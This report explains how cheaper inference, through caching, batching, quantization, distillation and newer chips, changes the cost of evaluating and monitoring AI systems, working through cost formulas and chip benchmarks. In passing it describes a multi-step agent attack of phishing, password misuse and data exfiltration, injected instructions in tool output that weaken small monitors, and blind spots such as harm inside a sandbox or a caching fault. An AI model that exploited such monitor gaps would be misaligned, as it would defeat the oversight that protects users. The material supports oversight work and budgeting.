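# How algorithmic efficiency gains change the cost of AI evaluation and monitoring

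## What an evaluation or a monitor costs to run

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots, coding assistants and agents run on these models. An agent calls a model in a loop and lets it search the web, edit files or send email between calls. Developers check these systems for dangerous behaviour in two main ways. In an evaluation, usually before release, they give the model test tasks and grade what it does. After release, they use monitors, which are programs that read what the model writes or does for real users and flag anything that looks dangerous.

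Evaluation and monitoring both cost money because they use computation. The price of a given amount of AI work has fallen fast, partly because chips have improved and partly because of algorithmic efficiency gains, which are better methods that reach the same result with less computation. Meanwhile, models produce more text every year and agents take on longer tasks, so there is more to check. Evaluation and monitoring also benefit unequally from cheaper computation, because an evaluation has to run the model being tested, while a developer can use any model that is good enough for monitoring.

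The target model is the model being evaluated or monitored. A program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing them with the key, but open-ended answers need a reader, and evaluators often use a second model, the judge, to grade them. Monitors are often models too. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor as a second system that reads the interaction and flags anything harmful. For an agent, the interaction is a trace, which is the full record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results.

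OpenAI already uses a monitor for its coding agent, Codex, which normally works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. When Codex requests to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent considers the user's intent and the likely consequences, then approves or denies the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. A model had to run for each of the 720 actions that the separate agent reviewed, of which it approved 713 and denied 7.

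### Tokens, parameters and the work behind one token

Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of a word. Providers charge per million tokens, with a higher price for output (tokens the model writes) than for input (tokens it reads). In September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for its small model GPT-6 Luna, and $2 and $10 for the mid-sized GPT-6 Sol (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Two months later, the flagship models GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices.

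The price of running a model depends on how much arithmetic it requires. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers set by training. To process a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an intermediate value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter per token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) builds a full cost model of inference (running a trained model) on this rule, but counts only the parameters that are active for each token. This matters because many large models now have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. The open model DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). One token therefore takes about 74 billion operations.

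We can convert that into dollars using Erdil's assumptions that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rents for $2 an hour and sustains 70% of its nominal 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Processing a million tokens with DeepSeek V3 then takes a little under two minutes on one chip and costs about 6 cents.

The rule holds for short texts. A model also relates each token to all the tokens before it, a step called attention, and the work this takes per token grows with the length of the text. Erdil puts it at four operations per token of context for every number in every attention head in every layer. With the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta (80 layers, each with 64 heads of 128 numbers), attention needs as much arithmetic as all the parameters once the context reaches about 53,000 tokens. A long agent trace can reach that length, though a chat message is far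 shorter.

### Why reading is cheaper than writing

A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel because they are available from the start. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to run the network again for every token.

The difference matters because the chip must fetch the parameters from memory on each pass. Take Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, on an H100 whose memory delivers 3.3 terabytes a second. Fetching the parameters takes nearly 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. A chip that writes a single reply thus spends about 300 times as long fetching as calculating. If the same chip reads a prompt of 2,000 tokens, one fetch serves all of them, the arithmetic adds up to 32 milliseconds, and memory no longer holds it back. Erdil writes the chip time per token as the larger of two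 terms:

time per token = max( parameter bytes ÷ (batch size × memory speed), 2 × active parameters ÷ arithmetic speed )

The batch size is the number of tokens that share one fetch. *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates that the two terms are equal at a batch size of 295 tokens on its example hardware.

Providers narrow the gap by writing replies to many users in one batch, so that one fetch of the parameters advances hundreds of conversations by a token each. They cannot close it, because each conversation has its own key-value cache, which the chip must reread for each new token. The cache stores intermediate results for every token so far, so that the system doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this rereading makes memory speed the limit on the attention step in writing, whatever the batch size.

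Measurements show that models process input tokens faster than they generate output tokens. The SGLang team, which develops open-source software for running models, served a DeepSeek model on H100 chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip machine, a ratio of 2.3. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 16,500 and 5,700 in a later test on the weaker H20 chip, a ratio of 2.9. At Erdil's rent of $2 an hour per chip, the H100 machine costs about 8.5 cents per million input tokens and 20 cents per million output tokens.

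Price lists show a wider gap, with output costing five times as much as input for all four models quoted above. Speed may be part of the reason. Erdil shows that smaller batches give each user faster replies but raise the cost per token, while the SGLang team aimed for volume. The price gap favours monitors, which process a lot of input and produce little output.

### The two cost formulas

An evaluation consists of a number of tasks. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, evaluators run each task several times. Each run pays for the target model and, where there is one, for the judge:

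evaluation cost = tasks × repetitions × (target model tokens × price + judge tokens × price)

Each "tokens × price" term covers input and output tokens at their separate rates. Suppose a hypothetical evaluation has 500 tasks and runs each one five times. The target is a flagship model priced at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. In each run it reads 1,000 tokens and writes 5,000, which costs 20.8 cents. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, reads all 6,000 tokens and writes a 300-token grade, which costs 1.5 cents per run. The 2,500 runs cost $557.50 in total, of which the target model accounts for $520.

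For monitors, Pramod and colleagues give a formula in the appendix to their benchmark. In its simplest form it reads:

monitor cost = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

The full version of the calculation adds up the tokens for every point in a trace where the monitor gives a score, and multiplies the tokens the monitor writes by the number of samples. Some of the monitors score the same message five times and average the results, which makes the score vary less but makes the written tokens cost five times as much.

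For a second invented example, suppose users of a large chat service have 10 million exchanges with the model each day, of 2,000 tokens each. A small monitor reads every exchange at $0.10 per million tokens and writes a 200-token verdict at $0.40 per million. Each day it reads 20 billion tokens for $2,000 and writes 2 billion for $800. The total is $2,800 a day, or about $1 million a year.

That figure depends heavily on how the monitor produces its verdict. Sampling the verdict five times instead of once would raise the cost to $6,000. Pramod and colleagues say that reasoning step by step before the verdict makes the output ten to a hundred times longer, which would raise the cost to between $10,000 and $82,000. The example leaves out the cost of the monitor's instructions, which it has to process with each exchange, and the wages of anyone who reviews the flagged cases.

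Two ratios help compare monitoring schemes. The first is coverage, the share of all outputs that a monitor reads. In the invented case it is 100%, and an operator who read a random tenth of the exchanges would pay $280. In OpenAI's snapshot it was 7.2%, because the reviewing agent saw only the actions that crossed the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do harm inside the sandbox, which their monitor does not cover.

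Overhead is the computation spent on monitoring as a percentage of the computation spent on the target model. It depends at least as much on the target as on the monitor. Suppose the target model reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500 in each exchange, and price is a proxy for computation. If the target is a flagship model priced at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, the service spends $320,000 a day on it and the monitor adds less than 1%. If the target is GPT-6 Luna, the service spends $4,000 a day and the same monitor adds 70%. Cheap models are therefore harder to monitor at low overhead, because few even cheaper models are available to serve as the monitor.

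### What happens when a monitor rereads a growing trace

Agent traces are much longer than 2,000 tokens. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of monitors weaker than the agents they watch, six monitor models each read 1,657 traces, averaging between 33,000 and 48,000 tokens per trace depending on the model and method. At $0.10 per million tokens, 40,000 tokens cost 0.4 cents, twenty times as much as one exchange in the chat example. With the study's basic method, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about a quarter more input tokens than GPT-5.4-mini on identical traces, probably because the two model families tokenize text differently. The price per token is therefore only a rough guide to what it costs to process a given text.

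The cost depends more on how often the monitor reads the trace. The cheap way is to read each message once, on its own, as it arrives. This misses harm that only shows across several messages. Pramod and colleagues describe a trace of 72 messages in which a user asks an agent to find a company's employee portal, draft an email from the IT department, send it to staff, save the replies, log in with the passwords they contain and forward financial documents to an outside address. Several of these steps would look like office work to a monitor that saw them alone. A monitor needs the earlier messages to catch the pattern, and the simplest way to supply them is to have it reread the whole trace each time a message arrives.

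Suppose a trace has N messages of m tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads N × m tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole trace after each new message reads m tokens the first time, 2m the second and so on up to N × m, for a total of m × N × (N + 1) ÷ 2. This total grows roughly with the square of the number of messages. The table gives the input tokens for hypothetical traces with 500-token messages.

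| How the monitor reads | 30 messages | 300 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each message once | 15,000 tokens | 150,000 tokens |
| Whole trace after every message | 232,500 | 22,575,000 |
| Whole trace after every third message | 82,500 | 7,575,000 |
| Whole trace after every message, repeated text at one twentieth of the price | equivalent to 25,875 | equivalent to 1,271,250 |

Pramod and colleagues note that the gap is smaller in practice than in the worst case. Several of their monitors give a score only when the agent itself has written something, so they don't reread the trace after every message, which is the kind of saving shown in the table's third row. Message lengths in real traces also vary.

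The last row of the table shows prompt caching, a remedy that agents already use. An agent sends its instructions and whole history back to the model at every step, so the target model's share of an evaluation bill can also grow with the square of the task's length. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how prompt caching reduces this cost. The system keeps the key-value cache of the text it has already processed and computes only what is new, as long as the earlier text hasn't changed. Providers pass on part of the saving. Willison lists cached input for GPT-6.2 Astra at $0.40 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price. With that discount, a monitor can reread a 30-message trace for less than twice the cost of reading it once. At 300 messages, rereading still costs more than eight times as much, because the amount of repeated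 text keeps growing with the square of the trace's length.

### Serving gains and substitution gains

The price terms in the two formulas can fall for two reasons. A serving gain makes the same model cheaper to run through better software or better chips. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the low-level code that runs the company's models, which, together with related improvements, cut the cost of serving by 20%. A substitution gain comes from replacing a model with a cheaper one of equal ability. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the small model GPT-5.6 Luna matched the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task.

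Only serving gains reduce the cost of running the target model in an evaluation. A developer who wants to know whether Claude Fable 5.2 will help someone build a weapon can't test a cheaper model with the same benchmark scores instead, because two equally capable models can respond quite differently to dangerous requests. The judge can be replaced, but it accounts for only $37.50 of the $557.50 cost of the invented evaluation above. Replacing it with GPT-6 Luna would save about $36, while a 20% serving gain on the target model would save $104.

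Switching to a cheaper model can reduce a monitor's entire bill. In the chat example, monitoring would cost $60,000 a day with GPT-6 Sol and $3,000 with GPT-6 Luna, at September 2026 prices. The switch also lowers the overhead, which is the monitor's bill as a share of the target model's. Serving gains reduce the monitor's bill too, but they leave the overhead unchanged if they reduce the target model's bill by the same percentage.

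OpenAI's reviewing agent for Codex ran on GPT-5.4 in April 2026. At the end of July, OpenAI moved it to GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Latent Space (2026), a newsletter on AI engineering. *GPT-5.6 Sol Rewrote Its Own Inference Stack* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, puts the saving at about tenfold. That includes an 80% cut in Luna's price on the same day, which made the model five times cheaper. At Luna's old price, the switch would have cut the cost by only about half.

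A price cut can reflect a thinner profit margin as well as more efficient serving, so it doesn't measure the serving gain. Besides the 20% from rewritten code, OpenAI reports a rise of more than 15% in the efficiency of generating tokens. Even if the two multiply in full, they lower costs by about 30%. OpenAI also credits better distribution of requests across its machines but gives no figure for it. Whoever pays for a monitor benefits from the lower price whatever its cause, but a developer that evaluates its own models on its own chips saves only through lower computing costs.

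A substitution gain requires the cheaper model to be of equal ability, which for a monitor means being equally good at telling dangerous behaviour from harmless behaviour. General benchmark scores are an uncertain guide to that. Trębacz and colleagues found, before the switch to Luna, that more powerful models were better both at spotting risk and at working out what the user had wanted. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, very small monitors held up well against harmful requests that a user had split into innocent-looking parts, but did markedly worse against instructions that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. An operator who switches to a cheaper monitor therefore has to measure how well the new one detects each kind of attack.

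## How better algorithms and chips make a model cheaper to run

Distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and more efficient forms of attention all produce a new model. A monitor can save money by switching to such a model, but an evaluator benefits only if the developer built the target model that way. Batching, caching, speculative decoding and better chips make an existing model cheaper to run, which helps both evaluators and monitors. Lower-precision arithmetic falls in between because it changes the model slightly.

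### Smaller and sparser models

Distillation trains a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). The developer runs the teacher on many prompts and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's answers. The student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the answers because they show which other tokens came close. After training, the student runs without the teacher. By the rule of two operations per parameter, a student with 8 billion parameters needs about a ninth of the arithmetic of a teacher with 70 billion.

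Distillation suits monitoring because the student has to learn only one narrow skill. An operator could have an expensive model score several thousand traces for danger and then train a small model on the scores. The student would copy the teacher's mistakes, and it might do much worse than the teacher on attacks unlike those in the training set. Distillation can also add work for evaluators, because each distilled variant of a model needs its own tests. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, expect developers to distil large models into variants that run efficiently on particular hardware.

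A mixture-of-experts design can save a great deal of arithmetic. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model that has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on each token. Each token takes about 98 billion operations, 3% of what it would take if the model used every parameter.

The saving in money is smaller. The chips still have to hold all 1.6 trillion parameters, and a large batch of tokens uses most of the experts. Zhao and Liu show that mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic for each byte they fetch, so memory limits them sooner. The largest ones also have to be spread across many chips. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit on a single server of Nvidia's B200 chips. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* points out that any delay in sending data between experts on different chips leaves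 the chips idle while the operator still pays for them.

### Cheaper attention for long traces

A more efficient form of attention can save a larger share of a model's arithmetic when the text is longer. Erdil's operation counts for Llama 3 70B imply that attention takes 2% of the arithmetic when the model reads a 2,000-token chat exchange, 27% for a 40,000-token trace and 74% for a 300,000-token trace. Making attention more efficient could cut the total arithmetic by at most those percentages. Zhao and Liu report that a coding agent's context can quickly grow to 300,000 tokens and sometimes passes a million.

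Attention also uses memory, because the key-value cache grows with every token. Zhao and Liu compare several designs on a model with 48 layers and a width of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, full attention stores 393 kilobytes per token, or 39 gigabytes for a trace of 100,000 tokens. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek's models use, compresses the entries for each token into a shorter list. If the list has 512 numbers, the same trace takes about 5 gigabytes, and a chip can hold roughly eight times as many traces at once.

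Sparse attention relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, such as the most recent few thousand. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a running summary of fixed size. Quilici and colleagues tested chips on Qwen3.5 397B, an open model from Alibaba that uses linear attention in some layers and standard attention in the others.

Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size, which has to lose some detail as the text grows. This matters especially for a monitor, which may have to find one harmful command in 100,000 tokens of ordinary work. Zhao and Liu wrote in January 2026 that nobody had fully validated linear attention at large scale. An operator who switches a monitor to such a model should plant dangerous steps at different points in long traces and measure how many the monitor catches.

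### Fewer bits per number

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. At 4 bits, an H100 would fetch the parameters of Llama 3 8B in about 1.2 milliseconds instead of nearly 5. The smaller parameters leave more memory for key-value caches. Chips built for low precision also do more arithmetic per second. Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom, performs up to 3.4 quadrillion operations a second at 8 bits and 13.4 quadrillion at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

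Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300 chip, running Qwen3.5 at 4 bits, gave 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100. That gain comes from a newer chip and more memory as well as from quantization. There may not be much more to gain from quantization, since Zhao and Liu think that even unconventional formats might get no further than 2 bits.

Rounding the parameters can change a model's answers, so an evaluator should test the model at the precision users get. If the developer serves a 4-bit version, testing at 4 bits is cheaper and more accurate, but if users get an 8-bit version, testing a 4-bit copy means testing a slightly different model. For a monitor, it is enough to check that the quantized version catches as much as the original did.

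### Batching and the value of being able to wait

Processing requests in smaller batches gives faster replies but raises the cost per token. In November 2026, MLCommons, an industry group that runs hardware benchmarks, published results for Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two of them. With 1,536 requests at once, the system generated 48,929 tokens a second, or about 32 for each user, and a tenth of the requests waited more than 9 seconds for their first token. With five requests at once, a system of the same class generated 804 tokens a second, or about 161 for each user, and nine in ten users got their first token within 0.2 seconds. If both runs used the same number of chips, each token cost about 60 times as much with five requests as with 1,536.

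A monitor that reviews yesterday's conversations can run at the slow setting. Most evaluations can too, because an evaluator can start thousands of test runs together and collect the results the next morning. The slow setting is less suitable for a monitor that has to approve an agent's action before the agent carries it out, like the one OpenAI uses for Codex, because any delay holds up the agent and its user.

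Some scheduling changes speed up writing but delay reading. The SGLang team added a setting that forces the chips to write for a while between bursts of reading. Quilici and colleagues report that it raised output by 141% on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but also raised the median wait for a first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. An evaluation whose target model writes long answers would benefit from this setting. A monitor that reads a long trace and writes a short verdict would probably be worse off, because most of its work is reading.

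Operators can also put reading and writing on separate chips. Zhao and Liu recommend this as the default because the two tasks place such different demands on hardware. They mention Rubin CPX, a chip Nvidia designed only for reading. Such chips would suit monitors better than chatbots.

### Keeping the key-value cache

Quilici and colleagues built their benchmark from recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request in their DeepSeek V4 Pro runs had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and most of the input was history the model had already processed.

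To reuse that work, the system has to store the key-value cache, and the fast memory next to the chip fills up quickly. Quilici and colleagues found 91% of the input in fast memory when 384 agent sessions ran at once on B300 chips. On B200 chips, which have less fast memory, the share was 73% with about half as many sessions, and the server's ordinary memory supplied nearly 20% more. For DeepSeek V4, fetching the overflow from ordinary memory gave 82% more output than recomputing it.

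Nexithon Technologies describes a longer test by WEKA, which sells storage, and the cloud company Nebius. The two companies served 512 coding sessions on eight B300 chips for eight hours. When the system could use only the chips' own memory, 60% of the text it processed was text it had processed earlier in the session. Adding shared storage for the cache raised output per chip-hour by a factor of 3.7.

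The saved text also has to be available to the chip that needs it. In one set-up that Quilici and colleagues tested, each chip kept its own part of the cache, and sessions often landed on a chip that didn't hold their history. The system reused 28.8% of the input when 96% was possible, and its throughput was 40% lower than when the chips shared the cache.

Monitors also process a lot of repeated text, because every call begins with the same instructions, which may describe dozens of kinds of forbidden behaviour. Suppose the chat monitor with 10 million exchanges a day has 3,000 tokens of instructions. At $0.10 per million tokens, the instructions cost $3,000 a day, more than the $2,000 for the exchanges. If cached tokens cost a twentieth of the normal price, as they do for GPT-6.2 Astra, the instructions cost $150 a day.

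Reuse works only up to the first token that differs. An operator should therefore put the fixed instructions first, then the trace, and last any question that changes from call to call. A monitor also can't borrow the target model's cache, unless it is the same model and its input starts with exactly the same text. (A probe, a small classifier that reads the target model's internal numbers, avoids the second reading altogether.)

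Caching can fail without any visible sign. Quilici and colleagues describe a fault in SGLang that put cached text in the wrong positions when reading and writing ran on differently arranged chips. In a test of finding facts planted in 127,500 tokens of shared text, a model found 2 of 128 before the repair and all 128 afterwards. A speed benchmark would have missed the fault because the system was fast throughout. A monitor running on the faulty system could have passed almost any trace as harmless.

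### Why faster writing does little for monitors

Speculative decoding speeds up writing by turning part of it into reading. A small draft model, or an extra part of the main model, guesses the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in one pass, keeps those up to the first mistake and supplies the next token itself. With a suitable rule for accepting guesses, the output follows the same probabilities as if the main model had written every token alone, so an evaluator can use the method without changing what the test measures. If each guess has the same independent chance *a* of acceptance and the draft has *k* guesses, the average yield is:

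tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

If speculative decoding drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, the main model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass. Cost falls by less than that figure suggests, because drafting takes time and the main model spends arithmetic on guesses that it rejects. When the batch is small, that arithmetic adds almost no time, since the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory. In large batches, it uses capacity that other users' requests need.

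TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño handled 1.5 to 1.7 times as many tokens per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB300 when neither system predicted several tokens at once. When only the GB300 did so, Jalapeño's peak lead was about 1.5 times. This suggests that predicting several tokens at once brings a modest gain at the most efficient settings, though it can help far more when one user wants a fast reply.

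The next table compares caching with faster writing on four hypothetical jobs. The target model costs the flagship prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the monitors cost $0.10 and $0.40. Cached text costs a twentieth of the input price. The agent step has the median input and output lengths from *AgentX*, and 95% of its input is cached.

| Job | Saved by caching repeated text | Saved by halving the cost of writing |
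|---|---|---|
| Test question: 1,000 tokens in, 5,000 out | up to 4% | 48% |
| One step of an agent under test: 88,000 in, 413 out | 88% | 1% |
| Chat monitor: 3,000 tokens of instructions and a 2,000-token exchange in, 200 out | 49% | 7% |
| Monitor that rereads a 30-message trace after every message, with a 200-token verdict each time | 81% | 5% |

Both monitors and the agent under test gain far more from caching than from faster text generation. Faster generation matters most for evaluations in which the target model reasons at length about a short question. It would also matter for a monitor that reasoned at length before its verdict.

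### Why operations per second mislead

Chip makers advertise how many operations their products can perform each second. For short prompts, that number is a reasonable guide to how many tokens a chip can process. Tom's Hardware lists 13.4 quadrillion operations a second for the Jalapeño chip at 4 bits and 15 quadrillion for Nvidia's GB300, which is 12% more. OpenAI tested Jalapeño with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, and TechRadar reports that the GB300 handled 20 to 25% more tokens per chip package. That is not far from the 12% difference in operations, even though Jalapeño's memory is almost twice as fast.

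Long agent sessions strain a chip's memory capacity. Zhao and Liu show that a chip can have spare arithmetic and memory speed but be unable to take on another conversation because its memory is full. At 4 bits each, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro take up 800 gigabytes. Splitting them across eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, leaves 41 gigabytes per chip for caches. Splitting them across a rack of 72 GB300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, leaves 277 gigabytes per chip, nearly seven times the room for conversations with about twice the memory.

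In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. The index, described in Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as the usual count of operations. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, each modelled request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. This is much closer to the workload of a monitor that follows a long trace message by message than a test with short prompts would be.

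On this index, a GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200. Nexithon Technologies reports that it has about 25 times the capacity of the older H100, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second. The two capacity ratios imply that an H200 can serve about three times as many agents as an H100. The H200 and H100 have the same peak arithmetic speed, so the entire difference comes from the H200's larger and faster memory.

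Faster links between chips also increase capacity. The GB300 comes in groups of 72 chips with fast connections, while the closely related B300 comes in groups of eight. In Epoch AI's model, each GB300 chip has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 chip. With faster memory and better links, total capacity for agent work can grow faster than total arithmetic, as Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

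The model predicts a smaller gain from the next upgrade, from GB300 to VR200, the chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. iXBT's article gives a figure of about 2.2 times the capacity per chip. One reason may be that, in the DeepSeek V4 Pro example, the parameters already take up only 4% of a GB300 rack's memory, so spreading them over more memory would gain little.

### Modelled and measured gains

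The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the modelled throughput, according to iXBT's article. The modelled ratio between two chips is still accurate if both fall short by the same proportion, but programmers often spend less time optimizing for older chips. Quilici and colleagues note that Nvidia and the developers of vLLM, another open-source serving program, hadn't focused on optimizing Kimi K3 for the H100's generation.

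Measurements of the improvement from H200 to GB300 vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives the counts for both chips. NVIDIA has published its own comparisons based on the *AgentX* sessions.

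| Basis of the comparison | GB300 relative to H200 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model, capacity per chip | 8 times |
| Agents served per chip (57.5 and 1.4), from Wccftech | 41 times |
| Agents served per megawatt (61,400 and 2,600), from Wccftech | 24 times |
| Throughput per megawatt, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from NVIDIA | up to 15 times |
| Throughput per megawatt, Kimi K3, from NVIDIA | up to 80 times |
| Cost per million tokens, from NVIDIA | up to 10 times lower |

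Part of the 41-fold gap comes from how the test was set up. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 without Nvidia's help and says the H200 may have more room to improve. The speed requirement also widens the gap, because the H200's count falls to almost nothing if the chip can meet the requirement only with a handful of users.

The same effect probably explains much of the difference between Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 times for the next chip and Nvidia's own figures. Nvidia reports that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 when each user gets 160 tokens a second. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports preliminary results for Kimi K3, where the gain per watt was more than tenfold at equal response speed. An operator whose monitor can respond slowly doesn't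 need 160 tokens a second, and so shouldn't budget for a 30-fold saving.

Cost per token is the measure in the table that affects the cost of oversight, and Nvidia's tenfold figure is the seller's own best case. The newest chips aren't always the cheapest for small models. Nexithon Technologies quotes guidance from Amazon's cloud division that compares four Nvidia chips. Compared with the basic L4, the modest L40S has about 2.5 times the throughput at 1.7 times the cost, while the H200 has 3.8 times the throughput at 3.5 times the cost. The L40S therefore does about a third more work per dollar than the H200, so a small monitor may be cheapest to run on a chip that couldn't hold the target model.

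Software can quickly change these comparisons. In tests by Quilici and colleagues, AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro until August 21, 2026, when a set of improvements to vLLM put the B200 ahead. DataCenterNews US reports Nvidia's claim that four months of software work made its GB200 chips up to five times better at giving fast replies. Evaluations and monitors both benefit from gains on existing chips, but an improvement in fast replies does little for a job that runs overnight.

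### Theoretical speed-ups and actual bills

Computer scientists often judge an algorithm by how its number of operations grows with the size of the input, *n*, ignoring constant factors. In autumn 2026, AI systems improved several of these growth rates. Whether that saves money depends on the constant factors and on whether the workload includes the computations these algorithms perform.

Even an instant Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, would barely change the cost of running standard language models, because they don't use Fourier transforms in their main computation. The usual fast method takes a number of operations proportional to n log n for a signal of n points. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that a circuit of the standard kind needs at least that many. Kasanmascheff describes this result, alongside one on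 matrices, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. For a million points, the logarithm is 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method uses fewer operations only if its constant factor is less than 4.5 times that of the old one. With equal constants, a tenfold gain would require 2^100 points, more than any computer can store.

Matrix multiplication looks more promising, because it makes up most of a language model's arithmetic. The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^3 operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81, and by 2024 it had fallen to 2.371. OpenAI's results of October and November 2026 put the best possible exponent at exactly 2.25. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.25 would reduce the number of operations by a factor of about 860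 if the constant factors were equal, but methods with such low exponents usually have very large constants. Another iXBT article, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), says that the November result doesn't make computers faster, because it establishes a limit and offers no new algorithm.

The savings are modest for small matrices. Kasanmascheff notes that Strassen's method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications, where the textbook method needs 64, but it also requires more additions and moves more data. When a model writes for a small batch of users, memory access limits its speed, so fewer multiplications wouldn't help. The limit of 2.25 applies only to exact results. Quantization and sparse attention save money by accepting inexact ones.

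3-SAT is the logic puzzle of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of short conditions. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose time grows more slowly. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* describes the practical effect as very limited for now because the method would need enormous hardware.

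The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does affect what theorists can say about attention. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that hundreds of papers used the hypothesis as a starting point, and Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* adds that researchers would have to revisit the limits they derived from it. Well-known limits on fast attention relied on its strong form, which says that for puzzles with longer conditions no algorithm does much better than trying every combination. Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde argued in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) that the time for attention must grow with the square of the text's length unless the strong form is false. Alman and Song showed in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023) that a close approximation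 takes nearly linear time if the numbers that attention compares stay small enough. Above a threshold that grows with √(log n), where n is the text's length, no method does substantially better than quadratic time, again assuming the strong form.

The strong form of the hypothesis implies the ordinary one, so the strong form is false too, and these limits on attention lose their support. This doesn't give anyone a faster algorithm for attention, because the proofs only showed how to turn a fast method for attention into a fast method for logic puzzles, not the reverse. Exact attention may still need quadratic time for some other reason, but theorists who believe so now need a different assumption or a direct proof. The sparse and linear attention in current models never contradicted the old limits, because it computes something other than full attention.

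## How fast the price of a given ability has fallen

Cheaper models, better software and newer chips all lower the bill at once, so researchers who want to know their combined effect look at prices. They choose a test score and find the lowest cost at which any available model reaches it, which is the capability price of that score:

cost per question = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

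capability price of score s on date t = lowest cost per question among the models on sale at t that score at least s

The price per token is easier to look up, but it is misleading when models write long reasoning before they answer. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million output tokens and answers a question in 500 tokens, while a newer one costs $1 per million but reasons for 8,000 tokens first. The token price has fallen tenfold, yet the cost of an answer has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 cents.

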